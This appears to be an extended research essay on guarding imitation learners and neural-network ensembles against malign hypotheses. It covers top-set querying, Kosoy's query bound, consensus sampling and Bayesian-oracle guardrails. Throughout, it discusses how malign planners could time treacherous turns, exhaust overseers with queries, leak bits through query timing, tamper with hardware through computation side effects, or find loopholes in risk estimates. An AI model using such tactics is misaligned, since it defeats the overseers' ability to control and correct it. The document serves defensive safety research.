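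One can object that the example leaves out two natural hypotheses. If a malign program can give "Hello" a probability of 1/3, so can a benign one, and it would benefit from the same lucky run. In a class that includes every short program, each malign hypothesis should have benign counterparts with the same knowledge, so the outcome again depends on the relative weight of the two kinds. Cohen and colleagues similarly hope that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too. This is reasonable for an imitator that considers every program, but a practical learner finds only some of the candidates and might miss the benign counterpart of its best malign one.

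Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for learners that cannot assume the truth is among their hypotheses. She explained it to Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. In this theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single one, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

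Her example is a stream of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a rule that is among the learner's hypotheses, but no hypothesis describes the odd-numbered bits correctly. An ordinary Bayesian learner must assign probabilities to the odd bits, and its errors there can prevent it from ever learning the rule for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits follow the rule, with no constraint on the odd bits. As long as the real distribution is in the set, the agent does at least as well as the worst case it planned for. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee because it would produce an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis.

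In the letters example, an honest hypothesis could make no prediction about the greeting, and then no run of greetings would count against it. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy thought something like this could extend the guarantees to the unrealizable case, but Christiano was fairly uncertain that it would work. Even if it does, a malign hypothesis could also make no prediction about the greeting, so the method would still need an honest hypothesis with enough weight to be in the top set.

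### Harm without a harmful action

The minimum controls what the imitator does, but a malign hypothesis also affects when the imitator asks for help, and might force a query when the demonstrator is unprepared, such as when a driver has stopped watching the road. Under this algorithm, the timing matters less than it seems, because the imitator learns what the demonstrator does when handed control. If an unprepared driver would crash, the accurate hypotheses predict the crash, and the imitator may crash without asking. The fault then lies in what the designers chose to imitate. They could instead warn the driver a few seconds before each possible query and record what an alert driver does.

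A planner inside a hypothesis can also send a message by choosing when to disagree. Picking one step out of a million conveys about 20 bits to whoever is watching. If its prediction is flatly wrong, it gets only one chance, because the query then eliminates the hypothesis. Twenty bits seem too few to do much damage, and the designers could hide the signal by adding queries at random. A large group of hypotheses with a common purpose could send more.

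A commenter in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raised a problem that the algorithm does not address. A computer has to run hypotheses to compare them, and running a program has physical effects besides its output. It takes time, draws power and switches memory cells on and off. On some memory chips, reading the same cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring ones. A hypothesis containing a capable planner might use such effects to tamper with the machine while its predictions remained perfect. The commenter called these programs "non-Cartesian daemons" because they act across the boundary between the learner's calculations and the world.

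The top set offers no protection here, because a hypothesis can do this harm even if it has little weight. The imitator has to run even the lowest-weight hypotheses to calculate their weights. The best defense the commenter knew of was homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. A program run this way can't control what the hardware physically does, because it doesn't have the key that connects its own steps to the signals in the chip. Cohen agreed that the gap was worth noting.

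## A sixth case: how many questions a bounded amount of malign weight can force

The cautious imitator in the previous case asks for help to stay safe, and the proven upper bound on its number of queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In the 2021 discussion of Michael Cohen's post, Paul Christiano gave an example in which any safe method needs a number of queries proportional to 1/w. Vanessa Kosoy then sketched an algorithm whose number of queries depends mostly on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight, which could be far smaller than 1/w.

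### A thousand decisions, one of them fatal

Christiano's example has N equally weighted hypotheses, one true and the rest malign. The imitator faces N decisions, and at each one a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Usually that hypothesis is malign and the majority is right. But when it is the true hypothesis, all the malign ones recommend the same catastrophic action.

At every decision, N − 1 hypotheses agree and one disagrees, so the imitator can't identify the critical decision. With N = 1000, following the majority gives the right action 999 times and a catastrophe once. If the imitator queries the demonstrator at ten decisions chosen at random and follows the majority at the rest, the chance of catastrophe is 99%. To be safe, it has to keep querying until it reaches the critical decision, where the demonstrator's answer refutes every remaining malign hypothesis. That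 takes about 500 queries on average and 999 at most.

The majority makes only one error here, well within the classical bound of about ten, but avoiding that one error can take hundreds of queries.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it could describe only the late phase of learning, when the number of queries would depend on the ratio of malign to true weight and no longer on the truth's tiny prior weight. Christiano wanted a proof, because whether the method was practical would depend on this step. Cohen agreed, though he worried that a formal version might just restate his claim as an assumption.

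### Asking only when malign weight could decide the answer

Kosoy's sketch proves something close to Cohen's claim in a simplified setting. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis specifies one of them at every step. The designers know that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. Before the first step, they delete every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.

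Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict action 0, and p₁ the total for action 1. The imitator follows this rule:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, take action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, take action 1.
- Otherwise, query, and drop every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

Suppose ε is 0.1, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.3. Even if all the malign weight is behind action 0, the other hypotheses still give it 0.4, against 0.3 for action 1, so the imitator does what it would have done without the malign hypotheses. If p₀ were only 0.35, malign weight could account for the whole lead, and the imitator would ask.

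The imitator never rescales the weights, so their total, W = p₀ + p₁, shrinks as answers come in. Once W is down to ε, no lead can exceed ε, and the imitator acts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The limit on queries follows in four steps:

1. A query happens only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε. The heavier side therefore weighs at most (W + ε)/2, and the answer eliminates the other side or this one.
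2. So after each query, the new W is at most (W + ε)/2, which means that the excess of W over ε at least halves.
3. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, W is close to ε.
4. From then on, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis, because the imitator asks only when both actions have support. Every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more queries.

The total is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 2^-20 and δ = 2^-30, that is about 20 + 1,024 = 1,044 queries. If one keeps halving until the excess is down to δ, the same argument gives a strict limit of 1,054. The theorem about the top-set algorithm gives a limit of more than 10^46 queries when the true hypothesis has this weight and α is a thousandth of it, although that theorem also covers demonstrators who choose at random.

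In Christiano's example, ε/δ is N − 1, exactly the number of queries that the worst order of decisions requires, so Kosoy's rule is as good as possible there. Christiano agreed that the rule settled the matter for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans.

It does not make the number of queries manageable when the ratio is very large. If ε is still 2^-20 but δ is 2^-120, the ratio is 2^100, and the limit is about 10^30 queries. Answering that many at a billion per second would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

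### What the designers have to know

The cutoff at δ removes some malign hypotheses by itself. A copy of the true hypothesis with extra code for a betrayal is lighter than the original, so the cutoff removes it if δ is close to the true hypothesis's weight. If δ is 20 bits too low, variants with up to 20 extra bits survive, and there could be about a million of them. If ε is smaller than δ, no malign hypothesis is heavy enough to survive.

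Kosoy acknowledged that ε and δ would be hard to determine, but expected any alignment method to need parameters like them. Setting ε too high only adds queries, but if it is too low, the malign hypotheses can lead by more than ε, and the imitator then acts on their prediction. If δ is too high, the designers may delete the true hypothesis before the first step.

The safety argument also assumes that an imitator with no malign hypotheses would be safe. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. This is a substantial assumption because most non-malign hypotheses are wrong about something, and a majority of them could recommend a dangerous action by accident. The imitator would then act without making a query, and because it learns only from queries, it could repeat the mistake.

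Christiano also thought that Kosoy's algorithm could need ε/δ times as much computation per prediction as a learner that runs a single hypothesis. At a ratio of 1,024, that might mean running a thousand large models instead of one. Kosoy hoped that an efficient learner could work with several plausible hypotheses, as long as the true one was among them. As evidence that this is possible, she pointed out that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program and somehow considers both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that such a program might need to consider only a short list of possibilities, whereas a learner has to search broadly enough to find the truth.

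### Demonstrators who sometimes choose at random

With a demonstrator who chooses at random, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making a flatly wrong prediction, and a single answer is then weak evidence of whether it is wrong. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with (ε/δ)² in this case. A ratio of 1,024 would then require about a million queries instead of a thousand, and a ratio of 2^100 about 10^60.

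He gave no proof, but a square is plausible. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 flips, and halving the difference between the coins quadruples that number.

Cohen was less sure that the deterministic result would carry over. If the probability of a query is always zero or one and tends to zero, the queries eventually stop. If it can take values in between, it can tend to zero while the expected number of queries grows without limit. For example, an imitator that queries with probability 1/t at step t makes about 14 queries on average in the first million steps and about 28 in the first trillion. Cohen's theorem bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities, so it does not rule this out.

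Christiano's second concern was how many queries would be needed if designers might want the imitator's chance of catastrophe to exceed the demonstrator's by at most some fraction, such as 1%. He thought the number had to grow at least in proportion to one over that fraction, so tightening it from 1% to 0.1% would take at least ten times as many queries. Cohen doubted that any algorithm could do better, and had not proved that his own could do even that well.

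### Related methods that ask an advisor

Kosoy's sketch resembles her earlier work on agents that can hand a decision to an advisor. She introduced the setting in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which required the advisor to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement for agents that can observe their own reward.

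The version in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) has N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. The agent regularly draws one hypothesis and follows the best plan for it. It discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. If at least one remaining hypothesis assigns zero probability to the advisor taking the planned action, the agent delegates to the advisor instead of acting. The advisor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently destroys value, and must choose the best action with probability above some minimum p.

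The number of delegations is limited because each one is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. When the agent delegates because of a planned action, one hypothesis with a weight of at least η assigns a probability above p to the advisor taking that action, while another of at least that weight assigns it zero. Observing the advisor therefore provides, on average, information at least proportional to η × p. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most ln N / (η × p), up to a constant factor.

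The logarithm doesn't get around Christiano's example, because the agent may discard the truth unless η is well below 1/N. With N = 1000, η = 10^-5 keeps that risk to about 1%. If p is 10%, the limit is then around seven million delegations. This limit grows faster than N, so this method also needs more queries than the inverse weight of the truth.

Plaut and colleagues later studied the problem without a Bayesian prior. They proved that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

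For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 100 queries, so the agent has to guess almost everywhere. In one version of the construction, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and half that on average. An agent that guesses wrong half the time then has only about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe through all million steps.

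They also give an algorithm that works when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense. It asks the mentor at random moments, and also whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with queries tend to zero, but the share of steps with queries can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on queries in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 queries in a million steps for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10.

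This algorithm would stop an unprecedented harmful action however much weight favored it, but it requires that similar situations call for similar actions. Approving an invoice may be harmless a thousand times and disastrous when one digit of the account number is different, so the description of the situation would have to represent the harmful invoice as very different from the harmless ones. And if Christiano's N decisions are all unlike one another, the algorithm has to query at every one.

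### Whether the betrayals would come one at a time

The ratio ε/δ gives the number of queries in the worst case, where each malign hypothesis starts to misbehave at a different time and forces its own query. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether competent planners would do this.

Cohen expected many malign planners to choose the same moments to turn, because some moments offer much more influence than others. Spreading out the betrayals would wear down the overseers who answer the queries, but a planner that turns early gets caught and drops out, so only those that turn later would benefit. Exhausting the overseers is thus a public good among the planners, and Cohen saw no reason for any of them to sacrifice itself to provide it.

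Christiano answered that a selfish planner would avoid a crowded moment anyway. If the imitator is almost certain to query then, the planner does better to choose a less valuable moment with a lower chance of a query. Cohen compared the planners to firms that compete until nobody makes a profit. Christiano replied that firms that could sell in any of many countries would not all crowd into the same one.

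Christiano then estimated the minimum loss. Suppose the overseers are willing to answer a billion queries, and there are a billion competent malign planners whose gains are the overseers' losses. If the imitator doesn't query at one of the billion best opportunities for harm, some planner should have taken it. The overseers should therefore lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity. If there are two billion planners who can't predict the queries exactly, the chance of a query is at most half at one of the two billion best opportunities, so the expected loss is at least half the value of the two-billionth-best. Christiano noted that the argument was not fully formal, partly because a planner's own presence might affect when the imitator queries.

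Cohen's reply depends on that effect. Since a betrayal triggers a query, there are no unguarded opportunities while the true hypothesis stays in the top set. A planner that understands this can settle for small shifts among acceptable actions, or it can wait in case others betray first and the overseers eventually raise α to reduce queries.

Christiano's conclusion therefore requires overseers to stop answering, or to loosen the rule, after some number of queries, while Cohen's requires that they never do. Cohen also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a query, so a betrayal that comes much later and still triggers a query could count as a success. Real overseers can answer only a limited number of queries, which favours Christiano's premise, but designers could shut the imitator down at that limit instead of letting it act alone.

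Evan Hubinger questioned whether the planners would be so selfish, since capable planners might find a way to coordinate. Cohen replied that each planner acts only once and none can influence another. A planner that turned early would help every later one, including those that would never have done the same, and he thought no sensible decision theory recommended turning early. Hubinger pointed out that the prior also contains planners that cooperate regardless. Cohen thought these would be longer programs and therefore have less weight, unless cooperation arose naturally from simple goals.

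Another participant suggested that coordination might be unnecessary if the planners' goals overlap. A planner might rather see a random malign planner succeed than take a 0.1% chance of succeeding itself and a 99.9% chance that the overseers end the experiment. Cohen thought few planners would have this preference, because a world that suited some other random goal would probably be nearly worthless to them.

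Scattered betrayals can also arise without any of these motives, because there are many malign programs. Christiano observed, and Cohen accepted, that if a malign planner is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, one could add useless or useful bits to it and get around 2^100 variants no longer than the true hypothesis. Suppose 20 of the added bits tell the program to betray at a fixed step, and the other 80 specify the step. Then for each of about 2^80 steps, some program betrays at that step and has as much weight as the true hypothesis. The imitator has to query at every one of these steps, so the human does all the work.

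The planners' strategy therefore hardly matters at a ratio of 2^100, and at a ratio of 1,000 the overseers can handle the queries even if every betrayal comes separately. The dispute matters most for ratios in between. If a planner is 30 bits shorter than the truth and needs the same 20 bits of instructions, there are only about a thousand of these fixed-step programs. Whether the imitator needs a thousand queries or closer to a billion would then depend on how the other planners behave.

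### When waiting for an answer does harm

Kosoy's last assumption was that asking a human can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour. She said this assumption deserved questioning but set it aside. Christiano worried about a correlated failure, in which all the well-behaved systems stop to ask at the same time.

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless cars in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. The outage also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns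 that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire.

These requests had nothing to do with malign hypotheses, but an imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree would have the same weakness. An unfamiliar event is likely to cause disagreement in every copy of the imitator at once, and it may also leave the humans busy or unreachable. Suppose ten operators can each answer 120 requests an hour, and a thousand cars normally each ask once an hour. If an emergency makes each car ask every five minutes, 12,000 requests arrive per hour and the operators can answer only 1,200.

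If the copies share what they learn, one answer can settle the same disagreement for all of them. Waymo made a related change after the outage, giving the whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the fleet was smaller. But such changes also show that operators come under pressure to reduce queries after a serious delay. If an operator of the top-set algorithm responded by raising α, waiting malign planners would get the opportunity that Cohen described.

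Christiano had earlier proposed a way to avoid most of the waiting. The system consults a human on a small random fraction of decisions, perhaps 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. The human can answer long afterwards, with plenty of time to think. This works well if the predictions are honest, but a malign hypothesis can corrupt them. A betrayal at a single decision would have a 99.999% chance of escaping the random check.

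Kosoy suggested reducing the number of systems whose queries need answers. People could begin with one AI project that researches how to organise the world, rather than using such oversight to control trillions of robots. A single research project can usually stop for a day without hurting anyone, and its overseers can give every query their full attention. A car in the middle of a junction has to stop safely before it can wait for an answer, so its designers have to work out how it will do that before the imitator makes its first query.

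## A seventh case: agreement among trained neural networks

The defences in the last two cases compare a long list of weighted hypotheses. Training a neural network usually produces only one network, and nobody can compute the posterior weights of all the other policies it could have learned. A natural substitute is to train several networks and act only where they agree, but this works only if the networks are unlikely to go wrong together.

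### What a training run draws from

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about how much we can learn about SGD from a Bayesian analysis. Hubinger expected developers to prefer local searches like SGD however much computing power they had, because comparing hypotheses across the whole space is so inefficient. Kosoy answered that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference in the sense that it learns from about as little data as a Bayesian with some rich prior would need. Hubinger accepted that SGD must be roughly Bayesian at some level, but doubted that this would yield error bounds or a way to find the N best hypotheses.

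How much safety an ensemble adds depends on what a second training run produces. Suppose each run independently draws a policy at random from the posterior, where malign hypotheses together have r times the weight of the true one and no other hypotheses remain. The chance that N networks are all malign is then (r / (1 + r))^N. Reducing this chance to about one in a million takes 20 networks if r = 1, about 13,800 if r = 1000, and about 2 × 10^31 if r = 2^100. But if every run ends at the same policy because it is the easiest to find, the ensemble is no safer than a single network.

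The best-known evidence for the first picture comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways, and treated two networks as the same function if all their labels matched. For comparison, they estimated how often a network with random parameters would produce each labelling, given that it fitted the training data. Drawing random networks until enough fitted would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

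The two distributions were very similar. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability in both, and the two probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The match was looser in some other experiments, partly because those needed a cruder approximation. Mingard and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture largely determines what it learns, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

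This is good evidence about ordinary generalisation, but it is little evidence about malign policies. A network with a treacherous turn would count as the same function as an otherwise identical network without one, unless one of the 100 test images happened to trigger the turn. A million runs also can't measure probabilities far below one in a million.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They endorse a weaker claim, that training reaches different low-error regions roughly in proportion to the share of random starting parameters that lie in and around each one. On this view, volume corresponds to description length, so a region that random parameters hit with probability 2^-n is like a program of n bits. They estimate that random parameters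 would match Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with probability one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits.

In principle, one could then measure the malign-to-true ratio by comparing two volumes. But a gap of 100 bits would be less than a ten-millionth of the total, and the simplest version of the estimator typically gives volumes that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version reduces this error but is still far from precise enough to detect such a gap.

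Other researchers have compared SGD with "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network fits the data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training data grow. This result favours the Bayesian picture for large datasets, at least for average accuracy.

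Average accuracy can't separate malign policies from honest ones, though, so *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) is more relevant. In its experiments on financial data, the choice of optimiser determined which function the network learned even when the test errors were statistically indistinguishable. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer a compromise between the two pictures by modelling the late stage of SGD as sampling from a posterior modified to account for which regions the search can reach. Each run would then be a fresh draw from only the policies SGD can reach, so even a large ensemble would never include an honest policy outside that set.

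### The cost of many networks

Running N networks takes N times as much compute per action as running one. Michael Cohen has argued that this overstates the compute a consensus requires, because a learner has to consider many hypotheses before it can pick the best, and most of the compute in learning goes into that search. A consensus method only has to keep the runners-up instead of throwing them away.

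That is a fair comparison with an idealised MAP learner, which ranks every hypothesis anyway. A critic replied that deep learning holds only one hypothesis at a time, so its only runners-up are earlier versions of the same network. These are similar to one another and worse at the task, and they may already contain early forms of any malign structure in the final network. The networks would therefore need separate training runs, which multiplies the compute used for training as well. The critic expected N to be large, since at least one network has to be benign and also predict well enough to be included.

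Cohen didn't want developers to train a network from 10^100 different starting points, and doubted that it would help much. He expected any generally intelligent system to generate diverse hypotheses internally, so he saw the task as extracting them from one network. He thought this might be tractable, but neither of them knew how to do it. Kosoy suggested a more concrete test, in which developers would train another model to make the opposite of each prediction, then compare how long the two models took to train or how large their parameters are. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to learn, the data do not clearly favor either one. This test would detect some disagreements that don't show up between separate runs, but it requires extra training for every prediction checked.

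### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that the developer already has k models, of which some s are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm needs only to draw outputs from each model and to calculate the probability that each model gives to a particular output. It repeats the following steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
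2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The refund imitator from the fifth case shows how this works when there are two honest networks, one malign network that has just begun to misbehave, and s = 2.

| | Pay | Refuse | Empty the account |
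|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Honest network 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Malign network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each round has a 40% chance of producing a harmless action. With ten rounds, the algorithm abstains only 0.6% of the time, and it never empties the account.

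The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is because, in any round, the chance of drawing and accepting an output y is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give y, which is at most the average probability the s safest models give it. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk per round is at most the average risk of those models, and there are at most R rounds. If the honest networks each gave the harmful action a probability of one in a million, the risk over ten rounds would be at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for every set of outputs at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

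Setting s too high is dangerous. With s = 2, if two of the three networks are malign and both choose to empty the account, the average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.5 for that action and zero for the others, so every output is harmful. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the minimum, much like the top-set algorithm, and one honest network is enough for safety. But a single malign network can then force it to abstain every time, because consensus sampling, unlike the top-set algorithm, doesn't learn from such disagreements.

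The chance of abstaining depends on overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of the safe models gives. In the table, the overlap of the two honest networks is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If more than half the models are safe and their overlap is Δ, the algorithm abstains with probability at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R

With s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R, so 44 rounds bring it below 1%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any method that abstains less has a weaker worst-case guarantee.

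Overlap can be tiny for long outputs, even when all the models are benign. Suppose two benign networks make a series of independent yes-or-no choices, one choosing yes 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 0.8 for one choice, but less than one in 700 million for a thousand. The algorithm would then need over a billion rounds to produce an answer, and the risk bound rises with every round. Real language models might overlap more, since a model that continues someone else's text often adopts its style. Still, Kalai and colleagues call small overlap a crucial limitation. They suggest letting one small, trusted model write every answer, with larger models supplying hints or rejecting bad answers.

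In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images. The two honest sources were both Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in ordinary-looking pictures. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It doesn't test the difficult part, because the two honest sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly, and the malign source gave its own pictures probability one, which made them easy to reject.

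The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. A single answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, which is 4 bits when R = 15, so a thousand answers could leak 4,000 bits. A harmful plan made of individually harmless outputs would pass too.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant of the algorithm that abstains less often. If every round fails, it flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of the better-scoring outputs it rejected. This needs care when R is small. With one round in the refund example, the only rejected output might be the harmful one, so the harmful output would get through with a probability of one in six.

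### The most cautious plausible forecast

A developer could also let a capable agent propose actions and use the ensemble only to estimate their risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyse such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each of its hypotheses is a theory of how the world works that also predicts the chance that an action causes harm. The guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

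Their main bound uses the top set from the fifth case. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and choose α below δ × w. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm according to any theory in the top set

The true theory is in the top set, so the highest estimate can't be lower than the true theory's estimate. A malign theory that underestimates the danger of an action therefore has no effect. It can still overestimate the danger of a safe action, which makes the guardrail block too much.

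Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. With enough such data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an estimate of harm at least as high as the true one. This estimate is simpler to compute, but assuming a fixed distribution excludes treacherous turns that depend on time, because a theory of a fixed distribution can't predict a change at step 1000.

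They tested both versions on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each arm but not which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so pursuing higher payouts conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes.

With α close to 1, the top-set guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The theorem guarantees 99% reliability here only if α is below about one in 100,000, and at that level the agent can hardly act. But no theory in the experiment was malign, and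 averaging works well when most of the theories are mistaken but not malign. The experiment therefore measures how much reward is lost through caution, but doesn't test whether caution protects against malign theories.

The paper contains one example that is much like a treacherous turn. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm has occurred, and another predicts whether someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't separate the two theories. If an agent tampers with the records, the data favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories are still in the top set before the first tampering. If the right theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering in time.

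As with consensus sampling, the hard part is applying the theorem to a trained system. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior. They acknowledge that the network's errors could be dangerous, and that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If the estimator and the agent are trained in similar ways, the estimator could also share the agent's mistakes.

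### Whether separately trained models fail together

Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that networks from the same basic training process behave very similarly, and expected the differences to shrink as networks grew. Measurements on language models support part of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models with the same developer or architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so better models may provide less independent checks on one another.

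*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure is encouraging for methods that require unanimity. All fifteen models can agree on a wrong answer only if none of them is right, so a rule of answering only when they all agree would be wrong on at most 1.6% of the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a more striking result for 37 models on a benchmark of over 12,000 questions. All the models were wrong on 160 questions, but they all chose the same wrong answer on only one, so the unanimous rule would have made a single error. The usual drawback is that a mistake by even the weakest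 model can prevent the rule from giving an answer.

Honest mistakes are only indirect evidence about malign policies. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, and models trained on similar text tend to choose the same one. They may not also learn similar hidden goals, but a shared cause of malign policies would make it much more likely that every network is malign. Suppose each of ten networks has a 50% chance of being malign. If these chances are independent, all ten are malign one time in 1,024. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that something in the data or the architecture makes every network malign, and otherwise each has an independent 37.5% chance. Each network still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are malign is now about 20%, and training a thousand more networks would not reduce it below 20%.

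Even an ensemble of malign networks does harm only if enough members misbehave at the same moment and choose the same harmful action. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that an attacker using backdoors would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. Networks trained on the same data could learn the same trigger without an attacker.

Developers could try to make the failures more independent by varying the data, the architecture and the optimiser. Kosoy suggested adding noise to training or evolving a population of networks. But consensus sampling also needs the honest networks to agree closely on what to do, and varied training tends to reduce that agreement. Nobody knows how to train networks that behave almost identically when honest but go wrong in unrelated ways.

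### Imitating someone who keeps learning

Cole Wyeth's 2025 alignment proposal relies on imitating a person faithfully over long periods rather than on agreement among networks. It also includes a protocol under which someone could consult a slightly smarter adviser without being harmed, as judged by their own values. Wyeth hopes to support this with statistical guarantees, and accepts that nobody can carry out the proposal yet because current imitation is not faithful enough in unfamiliar situations.

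A critic doubted that imitation could capture how a person learns, arguing that language models can reproduce how someone works something out over seconds but not over months. If a developer added a separate system to keep updating the network as it works, the network would no longer be a pure imitator, and the argument that imitation is safe would no longer apply to it. Wyeth replied that the training objective could remain pure imitation, because a good enough imitation of a person would also learn as that person learns. He saw no fundamental reason why future algorithms couldn't achieve this.

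If he is right, a consensus method would face a harder task than any of the tests above. Someone who has spent a year studying a new subject does things that are not in the training data. Honest networks could easily disagree about what that person would do next, and small differences between them would build up over the year. The ensemble would then have to consult the real person, who could not show what the imitation should do if they had not spent the year studying the subject themselves, as may be the case.
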